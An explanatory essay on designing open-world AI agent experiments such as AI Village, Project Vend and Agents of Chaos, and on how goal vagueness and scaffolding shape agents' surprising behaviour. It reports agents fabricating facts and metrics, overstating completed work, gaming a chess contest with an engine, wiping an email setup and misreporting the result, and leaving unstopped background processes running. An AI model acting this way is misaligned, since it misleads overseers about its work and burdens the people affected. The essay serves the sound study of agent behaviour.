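# Designing open-world agent experiments to produce surprising behavior

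## What an open-world agent experiment is and what counts as a surprise

An open-world agent experiment is a run in which AI agents pursue a long task among live services, people or other agents, while researchers closely study the agents' behavior. The task might be to keep a shop, raise money for charity or publish an app, and the agents often use real email accounts and websites, and sometimes real money. Such experiments multiplied in 2025 and 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes ten of them and connects their rise to a problem with conventional tests, which newer models were mastering almost as fast as researchers could write harder ones. Many of the teams want to learn how much an agent can get done. Axel Backlund, who runs Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop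 is run completely by an AI agent* that he wants instead to understand how models behave in situations he expects to become common. An experiment with that aim has to leave room for behavior nobody predicted.

An agent, in this literature, is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or email. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the action that the text specifies (a click, a command, a message) and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools, memory and procedures. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the scaffold in AI Village, a long-running project in which many agents share a group chat. Each session opens with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, tools and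 memory file, along with the current goal and recent chat. The agent takes one action at a time. After 40 actions it must choose what to add to the memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

The scaffold matters because it determines what the model sees and when it acts. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist and lets the agent rewrite its own instruction files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used OpenClaw. The paper uses words like "believed" and "refused" to describe an agent's observable behavior and makes no claim about inner experience.

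Six projects supply much of the evidence. In AI Village, the research initiative AI Digest gives models from competing developers their own computers and a new open-ended goal every few weeks. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs also has its own shops, including a café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco. The San Francisco store's agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email, chat and command-line access. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five parallel versions of a simulated town for 15 days, four with a single model and one with a mixture.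 CRUX #1, the first experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, had one agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's App Store review.

### The five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations by asking five questions. One is about openness, or whether the agent works among live users, services and platforms or in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the researchers control. CRUX #1 is at the open end, since its app went into Apple's actual review queue. Emergence World is harder to classify because its town hall and police station exist only in software, yet its agents receive real New York weather, news and web access. Akkil and colleagues say that the world is not a sandbox, but also that internet access comes "within sandboxed limits".

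Complexity and duration depend on whether the task would take a person days or weeks and involves many interdependent steps. Because the measure is human effort, the agent's working time can be much shorter. The CRUX #1 agent built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple's decision. The number of tasks should be small enough for researchers to inspect each one closely. AI Village got through 16 goals in its first nine months, whereas a conventional test suite may hold hundreds of items.

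Human intervention will be the hardest dimension for outsiders to score. An intervention is any human action during a run that changes what the agent can do or knows. Kapoor and colleagues allow it when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. They count only one of the five interventions in CRUX #1 against the agent, and they concede that treating a scaffold crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. Their survey lists the human role in AI Village as set-up only, but Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that the organizers stepped in during one goal to stop agents from misleading volunteers about payment and ethics approval.

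For method, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the conclusions rest on close reading of the traces (the full records of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results) or on one average score. No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world. They count tests in which an agent played Pokémon and a team of agents wrote a C compiler, though both ran in sandboxes, because each was one long task that humans could interrupt and that researchers judged qualitatively. They are more reluctant to count Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser. That was real work in a real setting, but its purpose was to fix Firefox, and such efforts qualify only when someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public.

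When the goal is to find surprises, openness probably deserves more weight than a neutral reading of the list would give it. It lets agents respond to events that the operator did not write, as Akkil and colleagues point out about their own live data feeds. The operator is the person or team that runs the experiment and can intervene in it.

The five dimensions come from the study of capability, meaning what an agent can achieve at its best. Two practices from that field work poorly in experiments on how agents behave. The first is removing obstacles for the agent. Solving a puzzle on its behalf does little harm when the question is whether it can publish an app, but it ends the observation when the question is how the agent behaves when stuck. The second is telling the agent that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues did this in CRUX #1, partly because success demonstrates the capability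 whether or not the agent knows. They accept that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a much more serious problem for studies of whether a model behaves well. There was a hint of this difficulty in their own run, when the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had earlier asked the team for help with credentials. They suspect that their instructions, which judged the agent on avoidable requests for help, may have encouraged this.

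### What a fixed test cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software grades automatically, usually by checking the end result. Such a grader would have recorded CRUX #1 as a success. It would have missed the invented phone number and the agent's unprompted decision to hand its status checks to helper agents, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that reliability and safety depend on everything an agent does during a run, so the end result alone cannot establish them. Open-world runs also reach situations that no test author thought to include, but they lack most of what makes benchmarks useful to science. CRUX #1 cost about $1,000 and the C compiler about $20,000, so nobody repeats such runs hundreds of times. With only a few runs, chance variation can exceed the difference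 between two models, which rules out a clean ranking. Other teams cannot reproduce the conditions exactly, partly because the internet changes between attempts, and experts have to spend hours judging the results.

### What counts as a surprise

Operators write down before the run which behaviors they expect. A surprise is a behavior that is absent from that list.

The list has to be written beforehand because events look more predictable in hindsight. In AI Village's first year, agents invented partnerships with charities, won chess games by consulting a chess program and sent strangers unwanted email. Tekofsky writes that all of these events "could have been foreseen", but that it was hard to predict how severe a failure would be and what form it would take. An entry such as "agents may make false claims" would cover nearly everything that went wrong in the Village, while one describing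 a particular email would cover almost nothing. A workable rule is to count an entry as a prediction only if it names the behavior, the people it affects and its rough scale. "An agent may send a few unwanted emails" would then fail to cover what happened when agents attempted to send about 300, most of them with fabricated claims.

Even with that rule, what counts as a surprise depends on who wrote the list. A careless team with a short list will report many surprises, so two teams' counts are comparable only if they put similar effort into predicting. Starting each list with the failures published from earlier experiments helps, though a behavior then stops counting as a surprise once it is widely known.

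Inaction can be surprising too. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use OpenClaw's scheduling features to work on their own. The agents rarely did, and they kept asking people for detailed instructions even after being explicitly asked to act independently. The repeated requests can be counted as surprising behavior, whereas rarely using the scheduler is only the absence of an expected behavior. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that bugs in the scheduler may explain part of the result.

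Most surprises have little to do with safety. According to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026), the agent that runs the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and the baristas later put its odd purchases on a shelf for customers to see. The mistake was visible, cheap and easy to undo. The phone number that the agent invented in CRUX #1 did even less damage, since it was reserved for fiction and Apple approved the app anyway, but it matters more for safety. An overseer cannot easily rely on an agent that sometimes asks for missing information and sometimes silently invents it, and the same habit on a medical or tax form could hurt someone. A reasonable test of whether a surprise matters for safety is to imagine the behavior in an agent with wider permissions and higher stakes, and to ask whether it would harm people or hide something from the operator.

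A new behavior is also different from a known behavior in a new setting. Shapira and colleagues excluded weaknesses that researchers had already documented in language models, such as making up facts, unless these had consequences for the safety or security of real users. They were looking for failures that arise when a model gains memory, tools, contacts and authority to act for someone. A single event can include both kinds of behavior. When one AI Village agent invented a list of 93 contacts, it made a known type of error, but every other agent in the group then adopted the list, and a catalog of single-model errors would have missed that spread. Reporting a known fault in a new setting is useful because operators learn that it persists there, but it should be counted separately so that an experiment doesn't look productive just for rediscovering that language models make things up.

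### Existence proofs

A single surprise is an existence proof, which shows that a behavior can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues argue that showing a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence, while one concrete counterexample is enough to show that it is vulnerable, so they did not try to estimate failure rates. One case is therefore enough to refute a claim such as "an agent would never do that".

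A single run doesn't show how often a behavior occurs. If a behavior occurs in one run out of ten, a team that makes a single run will miss it nine times out of ten. If another occurs in one run out of a thousand, some team could still see it on its first run. A team that saw the common behavior and a team that saw the rare one would write much the same report. For the same reason, a single run in which nothing odd happened is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

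A case also proves less about what is possible than it first appears to. AI Village runs one continuing copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. During a competition to sell merchandise, the copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to treat its next misclick as another system bug. Tekofsky does not know whether a fresh copy would develop the same pattern, and there is no way to find out with the Village's current setup. In *Agents of Chaos*, humans prompted most of the agents' actions, sometimes over many insistent messages, so several of its cases show what an agent and a determined person can do together.

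### Yield

Yield is the number of distinct surprises found in an experiment for a given budget. It depends on how many different situations the agents reach, how often a situation triggers something unexpected, and how often someone notices. An experiment that does badly at any one of these will yield few surprises, however well it does at the others.

It is easy to count one repeated situation as many. CRUX #1 spent about $975 of its roughly $1,000 on a single situation, repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. The wait did produce the cost-cutting described above, but repetition is an expensive way to look for new behavior. The chance that a situation produces a surprise also depends heavily on who else is present. Shapira and colleagues recorded at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks, while twenty people were trying to cause them.

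Noticing surprising behavior is the part of an experiment that operators can most easily neglect. The CRUX #1 team checked on its agent every day but discovered the invented phone number only in a later review. Traces of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single pass through them is sure to catch everything of interest. Adding agents or hours makes this worse, because a team of fixed size then reads a smaller share of what its agents did. The AI Village team once went through 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so, or about one per 1,700 summaries. Reviewers looking for behavior that nobody has described yet don't have a defined target like that one, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues published the full CRUX #1 logs for outsiders to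 analyze.

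## Vague and open-ended goals

The goal of an open-world experiment is often only a sentence or two in the agent's prompt, and it can leave four things open: the aim, which is the outcome the operator wants; the measure of success, which is how to tell which of two outcomes is better; the permitted means, which are the tools and methods that are legitimate; and the limits, which are things the agent must never do, such as overspend or bother strangers. "Win this chess tournament" fixes the aim and most of the measure but leaves the means open, while "Do whatever you like" leaves all four open.

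An agent given a vague goal has to choose a more specific target itself, because the model must produce an action at each step and the goal doesn't imply any particular click or command. In October 2025 the operators of AI Village told their agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and the agents narrowed this to a website where people can check which benefits they qualify for. The narrower target may come from patterns in the training data, the memory file or another agent's latest chat message. Once the agent saves the target to memory, every later session starts with it, and it guides the work even though the operator never wrote it. The target is an intention in a thin sense, because the agent's text states it and the agent's actions follow it. An operator can list the likely actions for a narrow task, but a goal this broad allows too many targets to list, and the surprising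 behavior comes from the ones the operator didn't anticipate.

Kozobarich observes that agents with open-ended goals often cannot tell when they are done, so they invent their own signals of completion. During the poverty goal, for example, the charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as proof that their benefits checker was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

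Even a precise measure can go wrong if the goal behind it is only implied. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a week in which the operators suggested reaching "inbox zero" as a side task and mentioned that some of the emails came from people who wanted to get in touch. Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once, which emptied the inbox without answering anyone. Goals without clear limits can also burden people outside the experiment. For example, a goal to perform acts of kindness led agents to send strangers thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam.

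### AI Village and its goals

AI Village ran 16 goals with 19 models in its first nine months, from April to December 2025. Tekofsky says the goals lasted 20 to 80 hours, but AI Digest's timeline lists several week-long goals at 15 hours. Each agent has its own computer, full internet access, and a Google account for email and documents. The project began with four agents working two hours each weekday. By June 2026 it had more than 15 agents working four hours, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. Kozobarich, presumably writing later, counts 27 agents and eight hours.

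The operators start a goal by posting a message in the group chat, then typically send one to four messages a week. They sometimes step in when agents drift far from the goal, but Binksmith writes that the operators often hold back to see how far the drift goes.

| Goal in 2025 | Hours | What the operators fixed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise as much money as possible for a charity | 66 | Aim and measure | The agents raised $1,984 |
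| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person | 48 | Aim and measure | 23 people came to a San Francisco park |
| Run the merchandise store with the highest profit | 31 | Aim and measure | Claude Opus 4 won with $126 |
| Design a benchmark for open-ended goals and take it | 79 | Aim | Two weeks of documentation; Opus 4 then claimed over 50 completed tests but had done a fraction |
| Complete as many games as possible in a week | 15 | Aim and measure | o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet |
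| Design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects | 36 | Aim | The agents recruited 39 of the 126 people they needed and never built in the conditions they meant to compare |
| Reduce global poverty | 46 | A very broad aim | The agents built the benefits checker and emailed charities about it |

The table combines the timeline with Tekofsky's account. A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they might contain inaccuracies. The details in these summaries are less trustworthy than the operators' messages, which AI Digest prints alongside many of the summaries.

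### Dropped goals

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 repeatedly left their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. In the clearest case, in August 2025, o3 was supposed to be completing games but scrolled through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. It kept searching the next week, when the operators let the agents do as they pleased. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes how o3 looked for a sheet named "Environment Matrix", queried Firefox's history database and finally sent an urgent recovery request to the project's help address. The administrators replied that the sheet had never existed. o3 then created a "reconstructed" version for the other agents to fill in from memory.

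The agent behaved in much the same way in both weeks, but it abandoned a goal only in the games week. In the free week, hunting for a spreadsheet was a strange but permitted choice. Experimenters who want to learn whether agents drop their goals have to assign goals first.

Vagueness also does not explain why o3 dropped the games goal, which was among the clearest that the Village ever set. The agents dropped another goal in September, when they had to form two teams and debate each other. They documented supposed software bugs instead, although an operator repeatedly told them to return to the debates, and 48% of the bugs could not be reproduced. A habit of the model or something in its accumulated memory is a more likely cause than the wording of the goal, but the Village runs only one copy of each model, so its results cannot separate habit from memory.

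Newer models show this habit less. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown it by the end of 2025. But when the operators repeated the charity goal in April 2026, GPT-5.4 did a new kind of busywork. It monitored the Village by repeatedly searching the project's history, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

### The chess tournament

In December 2025 the operators told the agents to compete against each other in an online chess tournament. The agents chose the website Lichess, where most of them struggled to move the pieces. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed for 28 sessions in a row before it switched to the site's programming interface, which lets software send moves directly. Within hours nearly every agent had switched too.

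The operators found that the only checkmates came from agents that used the chess engine Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. DeepSeek-V3.2, which won the tournament according to Tekofsky, was one of these agents. AI Digest's model-written summary praises DeepSeek's automated player but doesn't mention the engine, so someone who read only the summary would have missed this behavior.

The agents' use of Stockfish may not have been cheating, although Tekofsky writes that they "gamed competitive metrics with external tools". Lichess forbids computer-assisted players, and the agents noticed this as they tried to register. The operator replied that it was fine as long as they played only each other. He probably meant that AI agents could hold accounts, but an agent could just as reasonably take the reply as permission for any computer assistance, including an engine. On that reading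 the agents did nothing wrong, because the goal left the means open and the operator had just waived the only relevant rule. Stating at the start whether engines were allowed would have settled the matter. Forbidding them would also have made the experiment more informative, since any agent that then used Stockfish would have broken a rule.

### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents had a memory store and a tool for sending messages to a human operator, but could not act on anything else. Each cycle started from what the agent wrote at the end of the previous one. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run.

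The agent invented and managed a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own behavior in four, and wrote philosophy about its own nature in the other seven. One o3 run started with ant colonies and ended with a new variant of a route-finding algorithm. The agent wrote code for the variant but had no way to run it, so it debugged the code by reasoning through it. In a Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned a second attempt with broader categories.

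The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three. Only Grok 4 produced all three patterns. Szeider ran every model at a low temperature, which reduces random variation in the text and may have made repeated runs more alike. However, Grok 4's runs varied even at a temperature of zero, which weakens that explanation.

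The setup also pushed agents toward some topics. The prompt described the agent's memory and its existence in cycles, which made the agent itself a ready topic. The operator's replies to messages also steered the runs. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent spent its final cycles on how finitude creates meaning. Szeider attributes the self-reflective writing to training on human text and does not claim that the models are conscious.

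No agent asked for more capabilities, and none tried to keep running beyond its session. The lack of requests is somewhat informative, since any agent could have sent one to the operator. We can infer very little from the lack of escape attempts, because the agents had no tools for escaping and only ten cycles.

Much smaller models do less when they choose their own goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, set its own tasks and read and write files. Over many unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. These are common exercises in programming textbooks, which is presumably why the model produced them. Some of the repetition came from the scaffold.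 When the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, it generated the same task in the next run. Variety improved once the researchers encouraged it to store each task with the action taken and the outcome. They tested only this one model, and larger models can do more advanced work, such as designing an algorithm in Szeider's study. Memory probably matters for other models too, since any agent that loses track of what it has done is liable to repeat it.

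### Whether vaguer goals yield more

The best argument for vague goals is that some behavior only appears when nobody has broken the problem down for the agents. *My pitch for the AI Village* describes the project as "kinda an anti-benchmark" because the agents have to turn an open-ended goal into something achievable themselves. This went badly during a free period in August 2025, when the agents had access to a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks. Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, as each agent praised the last suggestion, the plan had grown to include buried time capsules, a story chain across continents and activation across 24 time zones. The agents then lost two days because most of them could not open the project's sign-up form. A goal with a defined deliverable would probably have prevented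 this.

But yield is the number of distinct surprises, and vague goals tend to produce the same behavior repeatedly. The Village's agents spent much of their August free week cataloging imaginary platform bugs, so in October the operators banned bug reports. The opening message quoted in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) let the agents choose any goal that didn't involve documents, spreadsheets or bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art that week and o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day, though Claude Opus 4.1 still produced a governance framework and a long retrospective. In the December free week, without the ban, two Gemini models compiled an "Atlas of Friction" that classified the computer's supposed faults, which was no longer surprising after the August catalogs. An operator then explained that nearly all of the faults were the agents'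 own mistakes.

Other agents stop working. In January 2026 the operators had the agents elect a leader to choose the goal, and the leader picked an interactive fiction game. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* records that Gemini 2.5 Pro posted every 45 seconds that it was waiting, and that it identified this as a flaw but struggled to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early, and the operators eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents.

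Competitive goals that set a clear aim but leave the method open have worked better in the Village. In February 2026 the agents took turns setting challenges they expected to win. On the first day, according to AI Digest's *Challenge each other*, several agents submitted entries before the official start. Claude Haiku 4.5 won by three seconds, and a poetry contest used submission time to break ties between perfect scores. By the end of the day agents were writing solutions to challenges that would not open for days. They did this without prompting from an operator, and their behavior is easy to interpret because everyone knew what winning meant.

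A game in March 2026 had even tighter rules. The agents built a video game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day. Anyone who rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without being caught. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, both on their second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a coded egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Because the rules required deception, the surprises were the refusal and the false accusation, which the rules made easy to spot.

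When a goal has a clear measure, agents may pursue the number at the expense of the purpose. In July 2026, each agent received a private goal to maximize by any means it saw fit. AI Digest (2026) reports that a "wellbeing atlas" grew past 81,000 patterns and that DeepSeek-V3.2 kept fabricating metrics until other agents corrected it. The result is still useful, because false figures are easy to identify when the goal specifies what to count.

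None of these comparisons is controlled. The Village ran its goals on different dates, with different models and with agents that remembered different things, and nobody there has given the same agents a vague and a clear version of one goal. Nachkov and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by giving their agent detailed instructions, ambiguous ones and none. It followed the detailed instructions reliably, gave up or explored too little with the ambiguous ones, and repeated itself when it had none. Their result is qualitative and comes from one small model. A proper test would start several fresh copies of the same model on each version of a goal and count the distinct surprises that reviewers find in equal lengths of log.

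The repeated charity goal shows how much the rest of the setting matters even when the wording stays the same. The 2026 agents were more capable, but AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they raised only $510 from 17 donors. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The Village's post attributes this focus partly to the previous week, which the agents had spent talking to agents elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that the agents had rules against contacting humans unprompted, while the policy that Binksmith describes lets them contact outside AIs without approval. Advertising to other AIs may therefore have been a fair reading of the rules, even if it was a poor way to raise money.

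### Fair readings, cost and harm

The more a goal leaves unspecified, the harder it is to say whether an odd act was a failure. Two checks settle many cases. If the act contradicts something the operator wrote, as Opus 4.1's governance document did in the October free week, the agent failed to follow its instructions. If the agent misstated what it had done, as with the inflated Heifer claims, it failed under any interpretation of the goal. Acts that pass both checks, including the mass archiving and possibly the use of Stockfish, show how the agent interprets open instructions and are worth reporting, but not as misconduct. Operators can make these judgments easier by writing down before the run which methods they would accept.

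Vague goals are expensive to run, even though they are easy to write. Binksmith puts the Village's costs at around $10,000 a month in June 2026, or roughly $2,300 for a week-long goal. A week costs about the same whether the agents spend it on imaginary bug reports or chess. Szeider's patterns appeared within ten cycles, so short runs are a cheaper way to learn what a new model does with complete freedom. Longer runs are better used for goals that have a fixed aim and measure but let the agents choose the means.

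An operator can leave other parts of a goal open but should specify limits as fully as possible, because strangers bear the consequences when agents guess the limits wrong. The Village now requires agents to request approval before contacting people who have not written to them first, and the operators approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the rule after noticing that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. The rule prevents some surprises, but each request still records whom the agent wanted to contact and what it planned to write.

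## Minimal scaffolding and broad permissions

A "minimal" scaffold can be one that gives the agent little help or one that puts few guardrails around it. Help (tools, procedures, reminders and advice) affects how well the agent does things, while guardrails limit what it can do at all. An operator can cut one and keep the other. For example, a shop agent with an excellent stock system might still need a person's approval for every purchase, while an agent with only a command line might have full control of its computer.

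Rules written into a prompt should be classed as help rather than guardrails, because they work only if the model follows them. According to the *System prompt* page of OpenClaw's documentation, safety instructions in the prompt are "advisory". Operators who want enforcement have to restrict the tools, require approvals or use a sandbox.

Cutting an agent's help and cutting its guardrails lead to different surprises. With little help, an agent improvises, gets stuck or stops, and the surprise is in what it tries. Having few guardrails lets an agent carry out whatever it comes up with, so it can change or break things in ways researchers didn't expect.

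One incident in *Agents of Chaos* involved both a missing tool and broad permissions. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Shapira and colleagues had not set up a tool for deleting email, so the agent offered to wipe its whole local email setup instead, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when the agent double-checked. The agent then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. With a delete tool, the agent would probably never have considered the wipe. If the wipe had needed the owner's approval, the agent would still have proposed it, and the researchers would have learned the same thing about its judgment without losing the mail software.

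### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw connects a language model of the user's choice to chat apps, tools, memory and a scheduler. Most of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its boundaries, USER.md a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md the long-term memory. The version that Shapira and colleagues used inserted these files into the prompt on every turn, meaning each time the agent responded to a message or woke up. By August 2026, OpenClaw inserted them on the first turn of each new session.

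Because the files load automatically, the agent doesn't have to remember to look anything up, but space is limited. By default, OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 12,000 characters, so an agent that writes too much in MEMORY.md stops seeing part of it unless it opens the file itself. Daily notes stay outside the prompt, so the agent has to search for them. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the agent to save whatever matters and then compresses the rest.

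The agent can rewrite these files, so the scaffold in the second week of a run may not be the one the operator set up. This makes odd behavior harder to explain. Operators need dated copies of the files to know which instructions an agent had at a given moment.

OpenClaw also gives agents two ways to act when nobody has written to them. A half-hourly check-in, called the heartbeat, starts a turn with an instruction to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code, which the software hides from the owner. A scheduled job, or cron job, runs at a set time, such as 7 a.m. every day, and can send its result to a chosen channel. An agent with a long task could write its next steps into the checklist and work through them every half hour with no human involved. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later design in which the half-hourly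 check is an ordinary scheduled job and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while it runs.

Agents in *Agents of Chaos* had an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could use any tool. Shapira and colleagues describe this as a departure from the default settings. By May 2026, however, OpenClaw's security guidance gave running commands without approval prompts as the intended default for a single trusted owner. The same guidance warns that anyone who can message an agent can steer it within its permissions. The researchers knew that letting many people talk to the agents went against the software's security recommendations. They limited the possible damage by putting each agent on its own virtual machine, away from the owners' personal files and accounts.

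### Agents that waited for instructions

The agents seldom used the heartbeat or scheduled jobs and kept asking their owners for instructions. Scheduled jobs often failed to run early in the study, until an upgrade on February 10 fixed the problem. But Shapira and colleagues observed throughout the study that agents rarely created such jobs unless an owner told them to. The faulty scheduler is a better explanation for the failed runs than for the agents rarely creating jobs.

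Thin guidance also took up the owners' time. One agent's instruction was to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because the instruction did not define when a message was finished. The owner asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricted it to unread mail. Getting this right took several days, and by the end much of the agent's behavior followed rules that a person had written.

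Reducing scaffolding can produce less surprising behavior, because an agent that waits encounters few situations. AI Village's agents must act at every step and get an automatic nudge when they go idle, whereas an OpenClaw agent can answer a heartbeat by reporting that nothing needs attention and then do nothing for half an hour. This difference might explain much of the passivity of Shapira and colleagues' agents, but they did not test the agents on a second scaffold. By May 2026, OpenClaw's standard prompt included instructions to continue until a task was done or blocked and to schedule jobs for later follow-ups, so agents might be more active in a repeat of the study.

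The study is more reliable than the lab's own website, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, which gives a livelier account. An agent may have written the website, which lists "a website about itself" among the things the agents have built. The website describes agents setting up email although nobody told them how, but the study reports that this took significant human assistance. On the website, an agent called Mira recounts cold-emailing everyone in the lab until someone told it to stop, but Shapira and colleagues had instructed the agents to send greeting emails. The website also describes agents repairing a crashed mail connection at 3 a.m. on their own initiative. This may well have happened, since the study describes such initiative as rare rather than absent.

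Agents that took little initiative on goals could still use their broad permissions to make lasting changes to a server after a casual request. A researcher asked one agent to keep writing the time to a file and to monitor whether the file went stale. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed the waste and confusion that would follow, but it left the first two programs running.

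### Project Vend, phase two

In phase one of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran Anthropic's office shop with few tools and lost money. In *Project Vend* (2025), a post on phase two, Anthropic says a lack of scaffolding was a likely cause. The operators gave the agent more help after phase one.

Almost everything added in phase two was meant to help Claudius. It got a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering anything. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic and Andon Labs also added two agents: Seymour Cash, a chief executive who set sales targets and decided on discount requests, and Clothius, who designed and sold custom merchandise. The outer guardrails barely changed.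 Claudius still could not pay for anything without going through a person, and Anthropic added no sophisticated new defenses against manipulation.

The shop did much better. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic counts the research procedure among its most effective changes. The procedure tended to raise prices and lengthen promised waits, but it made both realistic. Clothius made money on many of its products, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius helped. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts. The post doesn't mention Claudius again claiming to be a human in a blue blazer, as it did in phase one.

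Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, was much less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full price of a sale. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Requiring a manager's approval is nominally a guardrail, but this manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash.

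Claudius remained eager to please after all the additions, which Anthropic attributes to the models' training to be helpful. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

Several of the new failures depended on parts the operators had just added. Staff voted on a name for the chief executive, a post that the operators had only recently created. During the vote, an employee claimed that a whole section of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence and then announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, so the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius and Seymour Cash also had their own chat channel, and staff sometimes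 woke to find that the two had spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts stopped this. Anthropic compares it to a pattern it had already described in its documentation for Claude 4, so it was mainly a known behavior in a new setting.

The same thing happened with a better research tool when an engineer asked to lock in a price now for a large January purchase of onions. Seymour Cash researched wholesalers and drafted terms for 400 pounds, and neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The tool helped the agents produce a detailed proposal faster, but nothing in the scaffold prompted them to check whether it was legal.

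More help therefore doesn't have to mean fewer surprises. It removed routine mistakes but also led the agents into elections, contracts and staff management, where they could make new ones. Comparing the two phases can't isolate the effect of each addition, because the model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, the operators kept adjusting the setup, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. Discounts also fell partly because customers had grown tired of asking for them.

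### The Pokémon runs

Pokémon games became a popular test of agents in 2025, and they show how differences in help can be mistaken for differences between models. David Hershey of Anthropic ran Claude Plays Pokémon, and Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini Plays Pokémon. When *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the runs that year, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, which made Gemini look far stronger. But both models read the game's screens poorly, and Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text map of its surroundings. Joel Z was also still adjusting the scaffold during the run, and each adjustment counts as an intervention.

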